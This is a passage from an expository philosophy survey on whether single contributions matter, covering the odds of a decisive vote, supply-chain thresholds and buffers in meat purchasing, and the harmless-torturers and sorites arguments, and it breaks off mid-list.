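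Another method is to count how often past elections were tied or decided by a single vote. Mulligan and Hunter (2003), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, found that one in every 89,000 votes in past US congressional elections went to a candidate who tied or won by one vote. For state legislatures, the figure was one in 15,000. One-vote margins were rarer in larger elections.

Exact ties are too rare to support precise estimates, but researchers can use close elections instead. If all margins within 1,000 votes either way are about equally likely, then about one in 2,000 of the elections decided by fewer than 1,000 votes should be a tie. A researcher can count these elections and divide by 2,000 to estimate the number of ties. Gelman and colleagues rejected this method for the presidency because there have been too few presidential elections and the electoral college complicates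 them.

### Safe seats and two-level elections

Many countries have the same two-level structure as the United States, with voters electing a member for their own seat and the party with most seats taking power. The chance of deciding who governs is again a product:

P(decisive) = P(the seat is needed for a majority) × P(the seat is tied, given that it is needed)

The condition in the second part matters because a state's result is related to the national result. For California in 2008, Gelman and colleagues put the chance that its electoral votes would be needed at 18%, and the chance of a tie if they were at 1 in 100 million. A tie in California would most likely come in a year when Republicans were doing very well everywhere, and they would then have won the presidency without California. Multiplying the overall chance of a tie there by the overall chance of a close national result would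 ignore this relationship. New Hampshire had less than a 1% chance of being needed, but a 1 in 70,000 chance of being tied if it was.

In a safe seat, the local underdog has almost no chance, so both lower bounds are close to zero. Gelman makes this point when replying to a comment on *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. Between 15 and 20 million Californians vote for president, but the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million. This is consistent with Ord's bound, because 2*u*/*n* is much smaller than 1/*n* when *u* is tiny.

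*If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses "tipping point" for states that could decide which candidate wins nationally. About a fifth of Americans live in one. The article's rule of thumb is that a voter in such a state has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, rising to perhaps 1 in 3 million in a small, evenly divided state in a close year. The chance rarely drops by more than half when one candidate seems well ahead nationally, because the polls could be wrong.

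80,000 Hours multiplies the 1 in 10 million chance by the $17.5 trillion that the federal government spends over four years, and concludes that a swing-state voter influences $1.75 million. That figure measures how much money is involved rather than how much good the vote does, since most of the budget would be the same under either president. The same article gives a more useful example. If one party would spend 0.5% of national income on foreign aid and the other 0.3%, the vote moves an expected $17,800 into aid.

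One vote can decide a two-level election. In March 1985, when the Australian state of Victoria elected half of its upper house, the Labor and Liberal candidates in Nunawading Province got 54,821 votes each. The returning officer drew a name from a ballot box, and Labor's Bob Ives got the seat, which gave his party 23 of the 44 seats. A court then ordered a new election. The Liberal candidate, Rosemary Varty, won it in August, and Labor lost its majority. About 2.5 million people had voted across the state in March, and one more vote for either candidate in Nunawading would have broken the tie and decided whether Labor won a majority.

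That is hard to reconcile with Venkatesh's remark that a large election decided by one vote is unheard of. The Center for American Progress' *The Power of One Vote* describes another case, in which control of Virginia's House of Delegates depended on one tied race, and counts 18 tied local elections in Ohio in November 2021. Lists like this include only close results, so they show that ties happen but not how often.

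The Nunawading case may also seem to support the common objection that courts and recounts, never a single vote, decide very close elections. Brennan's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016), attributes a version of this objection to the legal scholar Ilya Somin. 80,000 Hours replies that each extra vote still makes a candidate a little more likely to win, by making a dispute less likely or by improving the candidate's position in one.

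Suppose that any result within 500 votes either way goes to court, and that each extra vote in this range raises Daisy's chance of winning the case by a thousandth. One vote then adds a thousandth to her chance of winning at each of 1,000 possible margins, instead of deciding the election at only one. If those margins are about equally likely, the expected difference is the same as in Gibbard's sum. In Nunawading, a tie led to a draw by lot, a lawsuit and a second election. One more Labor vote in March would have given Ives the seat without a draw and improved his chances of keeping it.

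### Can a forecast have two peaks?

Both lower bounds assume something about the shape of the probability curve. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker than It May Seem*, accept the narrow upsets assumption but argue that partial unimodality often fails. In their examples, the polls put Daisy at 52%, but an identifiable cause could leave her near 48% instead. The pollsters may have missed a group of voters who are hard to reach. A terrorist attack just before election day may hurt her because she is the more dovish candidate. A religious leader who controls 4% of the vote may switch sides. Or a close poll may bring out members of a minority who support Donald and usually stay at home. In each case, 52% and 48% are both likely results, and 50% is less likely than either.

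The deeper the dip, the more it lowers the chance of a tie. Suppose there is a 70% chance that nothing unusual happens and Daisy's share follows a bell curve centered on 52%, and a 30% chance that it follows one centered on 48%. Each curve's standard deviation measures how uncertain the result would still be if the voter knew which situation she was in.

| Standard deviation of each curve | Chance of an upset | Barnett's bound | Actual chance of a tie |
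|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 36% | 3.6/*N* | 12/*N* |
| 1 point | 31% | 3.1/*N* | 5.4/*N* |
| 0.5 points | 30% | 3.0/*N* | 0.03/*N* |

With a standard deviation of two points, the curves merge into a single peak. With a standard deviation of one point, there are two clear peaks, and partial unimodality is false because a result of 48% is more than twice as likely as one of 50%. Barnett's bound still holds, because the dip between the peaks is too shallow to violate it. With a standard deviation of half a point, the bound fails, and the chance of a tie is about a hundred times smaller than it implies.

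The chance of a tie in this example falls below 1/*N* only when the standard deviation is less than about 0.7 points. A voter who knew whether the religious leader would switch would then have to be able to predict the result to within about a point and a half 19 times out of 20. Forecasts are seldom that good. Gelman and colleagues describe the 2008 state forecasts as a very close match to the results, but the forecasts were within one point in only 22 states and missed by three points or more in 11. Part of that error came from surprises of the kind Liron and Enoch describe, but it would be odd if they accounted for nearly all of it. The surprises also vary in size. A voter who doesn't know whether the leader controls 2% of the vote or 6% should spread out the second peak, which fills in the dip between the peaks.

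Liron and Enoch's evidence shows that polls can miss by a lot, which is not quite what they need. They cite research on the 2016 presidential election, when some polls included too few white voters without degrees and late deciders moved towards Trump. They also reproduce Nate Silver's forecast for the 2014 Senate elections, in which Republicans were most likely to end up with 52 seats, but more likely to have 49 or 50 than 51. That graph shows how many seats a party might win across the country, not how many votes a candidate might get in one race. It does suggest that two peaks can occur at the upper level of a two-level election, where they would affect the chance that a seat is needed.

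Liron and Enoch report several replies from Barnett. One is that a second peak can make a tie more likely. If Daisy were polling at 54% and might lose four points, the second peak would be at exactly 50%. Liron and Enoch answer with the example of a minority that turns out only when the polls are close, and so cannot cause a surprise when Daisy is far ahead. Barnett also replied that voters seldom know where the peaks are. Liron and Enoch tentatively suggest that uncertainty about the shape of the curve may differ in kind from uncertainty about the result. It is hard to see why a voter should treat the two differently when deciding what to do. If she doesn't know which of several curves is right, she can weight each by its probability and average them, as she does with everything else she doesn't know.

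A weaker form of Ord's bound also holds if each situation, taken separately, has a single peak and leaves the underdog at least a 5% chance. The chance of a tie is then at least 1/(10*n*) in each situation, and so at least 1/(10*n*) overall. Liron and Enoch are right that Barnett's assumption is empirical and that nobody has measured how often it fails. But two peaks make voting pointless only if they are far apart and very narrow, with the 50% mark in the gap between them.

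### Backing the worse candidate

The discussion so far assumes that the voter knows which candidate is better. Brennan and Christopher Freiman argued in a 2023 paper that this assumption is the weakest part of the case for voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the power of individual votes "a double-edged sword", because a vote that can do more good can also do more harm.

Let *X* be the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate, and let *q* be the chance that the voter has picked the right one. If she is wrong, her vote does as much harm as it would have done good, so:

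expected benefit = *q* × *X* − (1 − *q*) × *X* = (2*q* − 1) × *X*

A vote is worth the full *X* if the voter is certain which candidate is better. 80,000 Hours notes that it is worth half as much at 75% confidence, and at 55% it is worth a tenth as much. At 50% it is worth nothing, however high the stakes. Below 50% it does expected harm, and the harm is greater in a swing state. For a voter with confidence *q*, Barnett's stakes condition becomes *b* × (2*q* − 1) > 2*c*. If voting costs $20, the better candidate must be worth more than $80 to the average citizen for a voter who is 75% confident, and more than $400 for one who is 55% confident.

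This factor assumes that a wrong choice does as much harm as a right choice does good. Suppose instead that a voter has a 60% chance of being right about Daisy, who would do $1,000 of good per citizen if he is right and $100 of harm if he is wrong. The expected gain per citizen is then 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $100, or $560. An estimate like this already averages over the ways the candidates might turn out, so multiplying it by (2*q* − 1) would count the same uncertainty twice.

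People disagree about how high *q* is for a typical voter. Close elections give some reason to think it is low. If a million people each had a 75% chance of identifying the better candidate and decided independently, about 750,000 would choose the better candidate, and a near tie would be practically impossible. So when the electorate splits almost evenly, either voters are barely better than chance, or they share sources of error, or they are not all trying to answer the same question.

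80,000 Hours favours the last explanation. Many people vote out of habit or loyalty, or for what suits their own family, so their disagreement is weak evidence about what is best for everyone. It also argues that a little research gives a voter a big advantage, citing a survey before the 2014 elections in which only 38% of Americans knew which party controlled the House of Representatives. But such widespread ignorance is also a reason for an average voter to trust her own judgment less, and a voter who knows which party controls the House may still have little idea whose policies will work better.

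Brennan presses this point in *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), where "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Brennan complains that effective altruists study the evidence carefully before they give to a charity, but often just make up a figure for how much better one candidate is when they discuss voting. *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis* (2020), a reply on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, accepts that a precise and persuasive estimate would take a lot of work, but adds that Brennan would also need to do a lot of work to show that most people have no good reason to prefer either candidate. This seems fair, since a voter can have good evidence that one candidate is better without knowing the exact value of *b*. Without any estimate, though, she cannot tell whether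 voting is worth an hour of her time.

But voting carefully takes more than an hour. Freiman, quoted by Econlib, compares voting to the SAT, the American college entrance test. The test takes a few hours, but doing well on it takes years of preparation. The cost *c* should therefore include any studying a voter does in order to vote well, but not what she learned for other reasons.

Whether the extra study is worthwhile depends heavily on where she lives. Suppose it would raise her reliability from 60% to 75%, so that 2*q* − 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.5. In a state where a vote for the better candidate is worth $7,500 in expectation, the study adds $2,250, enough to justify 112 hours of reading at $20 an hour. In a safe state where the vote is worth $75, it adds $22.50, enough to justify just over an hour.

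## What if we can tell that the threshold is far away?

A voter in a safe state has very little chance of being pivotal, because the polls show one candidate far ahead. Budolfson argues that shoppers usually know something similar. Companies keep spare stock to absorb ordinary ups and downs in sales, and a shopper who knows this also knows that one purchase will almost certainly change nothing. Philosophers call this kind of slack a buffer. If Budolfson is right, one shopper's expected difference is far smaller than the average effect of a purchase, and the expected-value reply fails for shopping, the case that made it famous.

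### The T-shirt seller

Budolfson imagines a man called Richard who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. They cost almost nothing to make. He prints 20,000 at the start of every month, and for many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. A neighbor buys the leftovers cheaply and burns them in a stove. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month instead of the usual 20,000.

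Buying a shirt affects production only if exactly 18,000 other shirts sell that month. Crossing the threshold adds 5,000 shirts, so a buyer would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being pivotal for her expected difference to be one shirt. Her actual chance is far smaller. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centered on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, which fits Richard's record. A total of 18,000 is six standard deviations above the average, and the chance of exactly that total is about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by 5,000 shirts gives an expected difference of about one sixteen-millionth of a shirt.

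A bell curve is unreliable that far from its center, because an unusual event, such as a celebrity wearing one of the shirts, could make very high sales more likely than the curve implies. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a craze, in which sales are equally likely to be any number from 16,001 to 20,000. The chance that exactly 18,000 others sell is now 1 in 400,000, and the expected difference is an eightieth of a shirt, which is much more than before but still far less than one.

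Budolfson concludes that Singer, Norcross and Kagan overlook how far the likely total is from the nearest threshold, and that this distance usually affects the chance of being pivotal much more than the number of people involved does.

### Buffers in the food industry

Budolfson thinks meat is much like the T-shirts. Some of it always goes out of date in wholesalers' lockers and on supermarket shelves, and ends up as dog food or animal feed. These surpluses are smaller than Richard's, but Budolfson thinks their reliability matters more than their size. If every link in the supply chain is sure to have some slack, the chance that one purchase affects a farm becomes "nearly infinitesimal".

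He adds that farmers barely react to tiny price changes. Ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford and accept whatever price they get. Many deal with bad years by feeding the herd less. Ranchers who lease government land usually fill all available grazing permits, and the number of permits doesn't depend on the price of beef.

Chignell (2020), in *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory*, invents a restaurant chain with the same structure. One chicken makes 20 sandwiches, and the chain orders a million chickens a month. It keeps that order as long as customers buy between 19.9 million and 20 million sandwiches. If sales fall below 19.9 million, it orders 5,000 fewer chickens the next month, and it makes a similar cut for every further drop of 100,000 sandwiches. The average effect of a sandwich is therefore 5,000/100,000, or a twentieth of a chicken,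 which is roughly the amount of chicken it contains.

But monthly sales have stayed between those two thresholds for ten years. Chignell concludes that if a customer called Oppy orders something else, the chain will almost certainly just throw away or donate one more patty. The managers accept the waste because chicken is cheap and they would rather have too much than run short. The chain's suppliers, their farmers and the hatcheries have buffers too, and a supplier who loses an order may find another customer.

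Ten years without crossing a threshold is weaker evidence than it seems, because its strength depends on how close sales came to the thresholds. If monthly sales were always within a few thousand of 19,950,000, Oppy can be confident that his sandwich makes no difference. If they varied across the whole range between thresholds, next month's total could easily fall just outside it. In *Counting Your Chickens*, a defence of the expected-value reply, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) calculate that the ten-year record still leaves an expected effect of more than 0.08 chickens for every 20 sandwiches, about a twelfth of the average effect. For the expected effect to fall below 0.001, a customer would have to be more than 99% confident that the month's sandwiches will use between 996,000 and 999,000 chickens.

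Nefsky's *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact* (2018) questions two assumptions behind Kagan's argument. Kagan assumes that a company that loses *N* sales will cut production by about *N*, but it might instead advertise or look for new markets, and cut production by much less. He also assumes that a shopper has about a 1 in *N* chance of being pivotal. The meat company Tyson produced an average of 40.9 million chickens a week in its 2013 financial year. If it cuts production only when monthly sales are 5% below its forecast, the shortfall has to reach about 8 million chickens. Sales are much more likely to be close to the forecast than to miss it by that much.

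Nefsky also reports a conversation with an executive at a large agricultural company, who said that the fashion for gluten-free food had caused a "5% hit in the market" and that the company had not reduced its wheat production. This is an anecdote about one firm, and its competitors may have cut back.

Smaller production cuts are much less of a problem for Kagan than distant thresholds. If a company that loses *N* sales cuts production by only half of *N*, the expected difference is half a chicken instead of one, which is still a lot of suffering for one dinner. But a threshold that sales will almost certainly never reach can bring the expected difference close to zero.

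### Knowing that a buffer exists

Hedden replies that thresholds still exist when there are buffers, which help determine where the thresholds are, usually by moving them farther apart. Kagan's arithmetic already allows for that, so a buffer undermines it only for someone who knows roughly where the thresholds are and how many other people will contribute. Richard's customer knows both because the story gives the figures. But few people who buy chicken could say how many chickens the world eats in a year, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds for long-run production.

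More knowledge usually lowers the expected difference and very occasionally raises it a great deal, as with Kagan's light above the butcher's counter. Hedden accepts that when people know a threshold is far away, it gives them no reason to contribute. For example, it would be a disaster if nobody produced food, but that gives an office worker no reason to take up farming, since the world is nowhere near that point.

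Hedden points out that consequentialists care about effects over many years, and lower profits this year leave ranchers with less money for cattle next year. Lower profits also discourage newcomers and may lead some ranchers to keep sheep for wool instead.

Not every farm has to respond, either. Isaacs and colleagues draw on work by Steven McMullen and Matthew Halteman to make this point. Most farms absorb a small loss, but competition ensures that some are always barely worth running, and these close when prices fall. If a purchase keeps one poultry farm open for an extra day, that can mean another day of suffering for 40,000 birds. A typical chicken spends 40 days on a factory farm, so this adds up to 1,000 chickens' lives. A purchase would need only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this to have an expected effect of one chicken's life.

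Hedden mentions that a buyer's ignorance of a company's thresholds and expected sales might not be enough. If the company arranges its production so that the two are always far apart, the buyer knows this without knowing either figure. Hedden sees little reason to expect such an arrangement in an industry with many independent producers, none of whom controls the total or cares much about it.

That is less reassuring about a single large company, which cares about its own sales. But a company can keep its thresholds away from its sales only by changing its plans when its sales change. If Richard's usual sales rose to 17,500, he would presumably start printing more than 20,000 shirts, and some sales figure would trigger that change. A purchase that doesn't affect the next order can still affect later ones by changing what the company expects to sell.

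### What happens if people buy a million more chickens?

Hedden's reply leaves open how large the expected difference is. Isaacs and colleagues try to estimate it, starting with changes in demand large enough for economists to measure.

American hatcheries hatched 8.32 billion eggs for meat chickens in 1997 and 9.62 billion in 2017. Over the same period, the US population grew by 19% and the average American's chicken consumption rose by 28%. The number of birds rose by only about 16%, partly because each bird now yields more meat. These figures therefore show that the industry responds to demand, but not how closely. It can also respond quickly to a fall in demand. When restaurant sales collapsed early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one processor smashed 750,000 unhatched eggs a week.

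For a more precise figure, Isaacs and colleagues use an estimate from a 2011 book by Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who found that each extra chicken people demand leads to about 0.76 more chickens. The figure is below one because extra demand raises the price, which leads some other shoppers to buy less. A million extra purchases, scattered across the country over an ordinary week, would therefore add about 760,000 chickens. This is an increase of roughly half a percent in the week's consumption. (It would not hold everywhere. A government that bought up and destroyed surplus food could break the link between demand and production.)

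It remains to show that one purchase has an effect similar to the average of a million. Gibbard's sum divides the total effect into a million steps, one for each purchase. They average 0.76 chickens, so if the first is close to zero, some later ones must be well above that. Isaacs and colleagues use the name "Parity" for the assumption that the first step is not dramatically smaller than the others. Let E(*N*) be the expected effect of *N* extra purchases. If the first step is at least a fraction *r* of every later one, then:

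E(1) ≥ *r* × E(*N*)/*N*

For example, if no later purchase has more than twice the effect of the first, *r* is a half, and one purchase adds at least 0.38 chickens.

The case for parity is that a million extra chickens would hardly be noticeable in any one place. They come to fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells over a thousand a week. If parity failed badly, either three more sales at the local shop would greatly change the odds that a purchase there matters, or those odds would depend heavily on sales at thousands of distant shops. An employee who knows her own store's ordering policy might be able to tell that purchases there are less likely than average to matter, but that can't be true of all purchases.

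Parity does fail for Chignell's restaurant chain, where 50,000 extra sandwiches could move sales from the middle of the safe range to its edge. Isaacs and colleagues think the real economy is more like a million independent shops than one giant chain. Their view is more convincing for shops than for producers. Tyson's 40.9 million chickens a week equaled about a fifth of American production, and a company of that size responds to combined sales at thousands of distant shops.

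### Averaging out a jagged curve

The uncertainty argument doesn't depend on parity. A graph of production against consumption may have long flat stretches and sudden jumps, but a shopper doesn't know where on the graph she is. Suppose she thinks this year's total consumption is equally likely to be any number between 9 billion and 10 billion. Her purchase raises it by one. Wherever the jumps are in that range, the expected effect of her purchase is the average of a billion possible steps, which is the total rise in production across the range divided by a billion.

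For example, suppose producers do nothing until consumption has risen by 8 million, then add 8 million chickens at once. The range contains 125 such thresholds, and she has a 1 in a billion chance of hitting each one:

expected effect = 125 × (1/1,000,000,000) × 8,000,000 = 1 chicken

Nobody's uncertainty is really that even, so Isaacs and colleagues prove a result that also covers bell curves. It uses a measure they call tightness. For a curve with one peak, this is the probability that the total falls within a band *N* wide around the peak. When tightness is low, shifting the total by up to *N* hardly changes the odds of being at a threshold, so the first of *N* extra purchases has nearly the same expected effect as the last. The result also assumes that higher consumption never lowers production, and that *N* extra purchases never add more than *b* × *N* chickens. If *t* is the tightness,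 then:

E(1) ≥ E(*N*)/*N* − *b* × *t*

As an illustration, they take a bell curve centered on 9.6 billion chickens with a standard deviation of 10 million. The band of one million around the peak contains about 4% of the probability, so *t* is 0.04. They set *b* at 2, which allows a million extra purchases to add up to two million chickens. This gives:

expected effect of one purchase ≥ 0.76 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.68 chickens

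Isaacs and colleagues warn against taking the 0.68 literally, and it is fairly sensitive to the inputs. If thresholds in the industry are worth 8 million chickens each, a million purchases could trigger a jump of 8 million, so *b* has to be 8 and the bound drops to 0.44.

The market estimate may also be less reliable for small changes. A million chickens is only about a hundredth of a percent of a year's consumption. Suppose the figure of 0.76 holds only for changes of around half a percent, or 50 million chickens. With *N* at 50 million, a standard deviation of 10 million is too narrow for the bound to guarantee any effect. But hardly any shopper could predict national consumption that precisely, which would mean being within about 0.2% in 19 cases out of 20. If her standard deviation is 100 million, or about 1%, the bound is a little over a third of a chicken.

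The exact size of the expected effect seldom matters for deciding what to eat. Isaacs and colleagues note that an expected effect of 0.25 would be like cutting a chicken's time on the farm from 40 days to ten, which would hardly make the farm acceptable. Hedden suggests that one chicken's suffering plausibly outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, so even an expected effect of 0.01 would be enough to outweigh the pleasure of eating one.

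### Does the signal get lost?

Budolfson describes a purchase as a signal that has to travel along a supply chain and will almost certainly disappear on the way. Isaacs and colleagues first reply that waste alone doesn't block a signal. They imagine two shops. Frugalmart orders the number of chickens it expects to sell next month. ProdigalCo orders that number plus a thousand, and most of the extra chickens go to waste. ProdigalCo's orders are always larger, but they rise and fall with its sales just as Frugalmart's do.

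Next, suppose that signals do get lost. Only one in ten changes in retailers' orders reaches the wholesaler, and only one in ten of the wholesaler's changes reaches the farm. The signal from a single purchase then has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the farm. But on average only 10,000 out of a million purchases would get through, so the total effect of a million purchases would also fall by a factor of 100. Since large changes in demand do have large effects on production, losses on this scale cannot be happening.

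This is a good answer to the claim that supply chains lose information at random, but it doesn't deal with buffers that stop small changes and let large ones through. Isaacs and colleagues need the uncertainty argument for those. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a related point about such buffers in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021). Chappell uses "chunky fallacy" for the belief that a system can respond to large changes without being sensitive to any small ones. The belief is mistaken because enough small changes make a large one.

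In another of Budolfson's examples, someone turns off the lights at home. He says that the change in her meter reading gets lost in insignificant digits when the power company adds up its customers' readings. If the company rounds the total to the nearest thousand units, saving one unit usually doesn't change the rounded total, but about one time in a thousand it lowers that total by a thousand.

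Many people will still feel sure that the staff at the meat counter would do nothing differently if one customer stayed away. Isaacs and colleagues agree that this is almost always true. But a purchase can have a significant expected effect even when it is very unlikely to have a significant actual effect. They add that people tend to round small probabilities down to zero, so intuition is a poor guide to whether a chance is small enough to ignore.

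### When the whole group would fail

A buffer can make a shopper confident that the threshold is far away only if other people's behavior is predictable. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell argues that social movements make that behavior less predictable. Someone thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons should suspect that others may be thinking the same, and so should be less sure that demand will stay the same.

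Chappell also questions whether a reliable buffer would be a problem for consequentialism. The inefficacy problem is troubling because consequentialism seems to imply that each person should not bother to change, but that what they all do together is wrong. Let *B* be the number of people who would have to change their behavior to get through the buffer, and *C* the number who would be willing to change if morality required it. If *B* is greater than *C*, the willing people would fail even if all of them acted. Consequentialism then correctly implies that they should not bother, either individually or as a group.

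Suppose Chignell's restaurant chain expects to sell 19,950,000 sandwiches, and sales would have to drop by just over 50,000 before it ordered fewer chickens. If only 2,000 customers would be willing to give up a sandwich a month, they would save no chickens even if they all did it, and they would do better to try something else. If 200,000 customers would be willing, they could succeed together, and Chappell thinks that none of them would then have grounds for being so confident that sales won't drop that far.

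That last claim goes too far. People who would be willing to act may never do so, perhaps because nobody has asked them. If Oppy knows that only 2,000 of the 200,000 will give up a sandwich this month, joining them is pointless, even though all 200,000 together could save thousands of chickens. So the advice to Oppy can still differ from the advice to the group, but only if he has very good information about what the others will do.

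### A duty with conditions

Even if the expected-value reply survives buffers, it doesn't establish a general duty to give up meat. In *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, Aylsworth and Pham adapt Norcross's thought experiment about a chocolate mousse whose special flavor comes from tortured puppies. One restaurant tortures a puppy after every ten orders, and a more efficient one does so after every 100,000. A customer should weigh a puppy's suffering against the extra pleasure of ten mousses at the first restaurant and of 100,000 at the second. Aylsworth and Pham compare the risk in the second case to an average American driver's chance of killing someone in the next month, a risk people routinely accept.

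The contrast has little to do with thresholds, though. The more efficient restaurant tortures one ten-thousandth as many puppies per mousse, so each order also does much less harm on average. In Norcross's and Kagan's examples, a higher threshold comes with a proportionally larger harm.

Aylsworth and Pham also consider a burger chain that slaughters its own cattle. A steer yields about 570 pounds of usable beef, enough for 4,560 two-ounce burgers. If we ignore waste, each burger has a 1 in 4,560 chance of requiring another steer. A chicken makes a meal for only two or three people, so a chicken sandwich has a far greater chance of requiring another chicken. By this reasoning, someone who eats at a chicken restaurant should switch to burgers. If a growth hormone raised a steer's yield to 600 pounds, each burger would become slightly less objectionable. Aylsworth and Pham conclude that whether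 to eat meat "depends", sometimes on rather arbitrary facts, and that eating it is often permissible if we judge by expected value.

However, they understate the chance. They say that a man who eats a burger every Friday for thirty years, or about 1,560 burgers, is still highly unlikely ever to make a difference. But on their own figures, he has roughly a 29% chance of requiring at least one more steer, and his expected total is about a third of a steer.

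They are right that the reply cannot establish an unconditional duty. Hedden also concedes that no argument could show that a purchase is wrong regardless of the buyer's evidence. But this should not trouble consequentialists, who think an act's rightness always depends on its likely effects. It would be stranger if the number of animals used to produce a meal made no difference to whether buying it was wrong.

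### Comparing uncertainty with the gap between thresholds

A contributor can check whether the average effect is a good guide by comparing the width of her uncertainty with the distance between thresholds. Suppose a supplier makes another 100 units each time sales pass a multiple of 100, so the average effect of a sale is one unit. Suppose also that a buyer's uncertainty about other people's purchases follows a bell curve. The guaranteed minimum in the table comes from the result Isaacs and colleagues prove. The last two columns give the actual expected effect for two forecasts.

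| Standard deviation of her forecast | Guaranteed minimum | Forecast halfway between thresholds | Forecast exactly at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 1.60 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.00003 | 3.99 |

If the forecast's standard deviation is at least half the gap between thresholds, the average effect is an excellent estimate of the expected effect, wherever the forecast falls. If it is a quarter of the gap, the forecast's position begins to matter. If it is a tenth of the gap, the average is useless as an estimate, because the expected effect can be anywhere from almost nothing to four times the average, depending on where the forecast falls.

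When there is only one threshold, or the thresholds are unevenly spaced, a contributor also has to consider how far away the nearest one is. Richard's customer can predict sales to within about a thousand, and the threshold is 3,000 above the likely total, so her purchase has almost no expected effect. A shopper whose forecast of national chicken consumption has a standard deviation of 100 million chickens can use the average effect unless the thresholds are more than 200 million chickens (about 2% of a year's consumption) apart.

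The relevant uncertainty is about how far the total is from the threshold, not about the total alone. Suppose Tyson cuts production only when sales are 5% below its forecast, and its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1%. A cut then requires a miss of five standard deviations, and the shopper can know this without knowing how many chickens Tyson sells. Her purchase will almost certainly not affect Tyson's response to this month's sales, so nearly all of its expected effect comes from the small change it makes to the company's later forecasts.

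## Must some single contribution change the outcome?

The expected-value reply works only if, at some point, one more contribution changes the outcome. Elections, petitions and chicken orders all have such a point, but Drops of Water may not. Each added pint gives each wounded man only an extra thousandth of a pint, and perhaps that never makes anyone feel better.

### A thousand switches

Kagan discusses a harsher case, adapted from Parfit's example of the harmless torturers. A machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person, sends a current through a victim. He feels nothing when every switch is off and is in agony when they are all on, but each switch adds so little current that he can't tell whether 777 or 778 are on. If two settings that he can't tell apart are equally painful, the 778th torturer does him no harm, and neither does any other.

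Kagan agrees that this would be a serious problem for consequentialists, but he argues that no such case is possible. Suppose someone asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. At setting 0 he says no. If each setting feels just like the one before it, he must also say no at setting 1, at setting 2, and so on up to setting 1,000. But at setting 1,000 he would in fact say yes, so at least one setting must feel different from the one before it.

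The change could be slight. The victim might hesitate for the first time, or mention mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10. He might also notice no difference between settings 66 and 67 when he compares them directly, even though 66 feels the same as no current and 67 does not.

If Kagan is right, the torturers are in much the same position as the butcher's customers. Most switches may do nothing, but each has some chance of making the pain worse.

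### Heaps of sand

Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011. According to Hedden, one of her objections is that Kagan simply dismisses the sorites paradox. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap either. The reasoning must go wrong somewhere, but many people would rather leave the paradox unsolved than accept that heaps begin at, say, exactly 1,704 grains. "Heap" is vague, meaning it has no sharp boundary. If "in pain" is vague in the same way, the first and last settings can differ enormously without any one switch making the difference.

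Nefsky also doubts that the victim's answers are a reliable guide to what he feels. His answer might change at some switch because the current has damaged his tissues a little more, even though the pain feels the same. Even if some setting feels different from the one before, it need not feel worse.

Another of her examples doesn't involve feelings. Two poor communities have equal claims to a supply of clean water, and fairness requires dividing it roughly equally. Moving a few drops from one share to the other doesn't seem to make the division less fair. But if someone keeps moving drops, one community eventually has no water. Kagan's argument doesn't help here because it relies on asking someone how each change feels.

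### Hedden's proof

Hedden accepts that Kagan's argument has these weaknesses and offers one that doesn't rely on anybody's reports. It starts from the claim that "exactly as painful as" is a transitive relation. In other words, if A is exactly as painful as B, and B is exactly as painful as C, then A is exactly as painful as C. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that each setting is exactly as painful as the one before it.
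2. Then setting 1 is exactly as painful as setting 0, setting 2 is exactly as painful as setting 1, and so on up to setting 1,000.
3. By transitivity, setting 1,000 is exactly as painful as setting 0.
4. But setting 1,000 is agony and setting 0 is painless, so the supposition is false.

So at least one setting is not exactly as painful as the one before it. The same reasoning applies to "exactly as fair as" and "exactly as good as". If the last outcome in a series is worse than the first, the outcomes cannot all be exactly as good as their neighbors.

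The harmless torturers case is confusing because being unable to tell two things apart is not transitive. The victim can't tell setting 0 from setting 1, or setting 1 from setting 2, but he can tell setting 0 from setting 1,000. Hedden points out that nobody would define two things as equally hot just because a thermometer gives the same reading for both. He also imagines an animal that feels many levels of pain but can distinguish only very slight pain from very intense pain. The difference between slight and moderate pain would surely still matter to that animal.

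Hedden claims only that some switch changes how painful the experience is. He leaves open whether any switch takes the victim from "not in pain" to "in pain", and he doesn't claim to have solved the sorites paradox. The idea that one grain never makes a heap is very tempting, much more so than the idea that neighboring settings are *exactly* equally painful, rather than almost exactly.

The proof fails if transitivity does. The philosopher Larry Temkin suggests defining "larger" as "heavier or taller". On that definition, Ann can be larger than Bob because she is heavier, and Bob larger than Cal because he is taller, although Cal is both heavier and taller than Ann. Hedden answers that "larger" doesn't work like that, and that standard linguistic theories treat all such comparisons as transitive. He admits that there is little further argument to give here. But if we give up transitivity,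 we have to accept that a world without suffering could be exactly as good as a second world, and the second exactly as good as a third, even though the third was a catastrophe.

### Vague words and vague facts

Chappell's *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* is less patient with the idea that many harmless acts can add up to a harm. Two of the five fallacies are the chunky fallacy, which came up in connection with meat, and "rounding to zero", which means treating a tiny chance as no chance at all. The other three concern individual steps:

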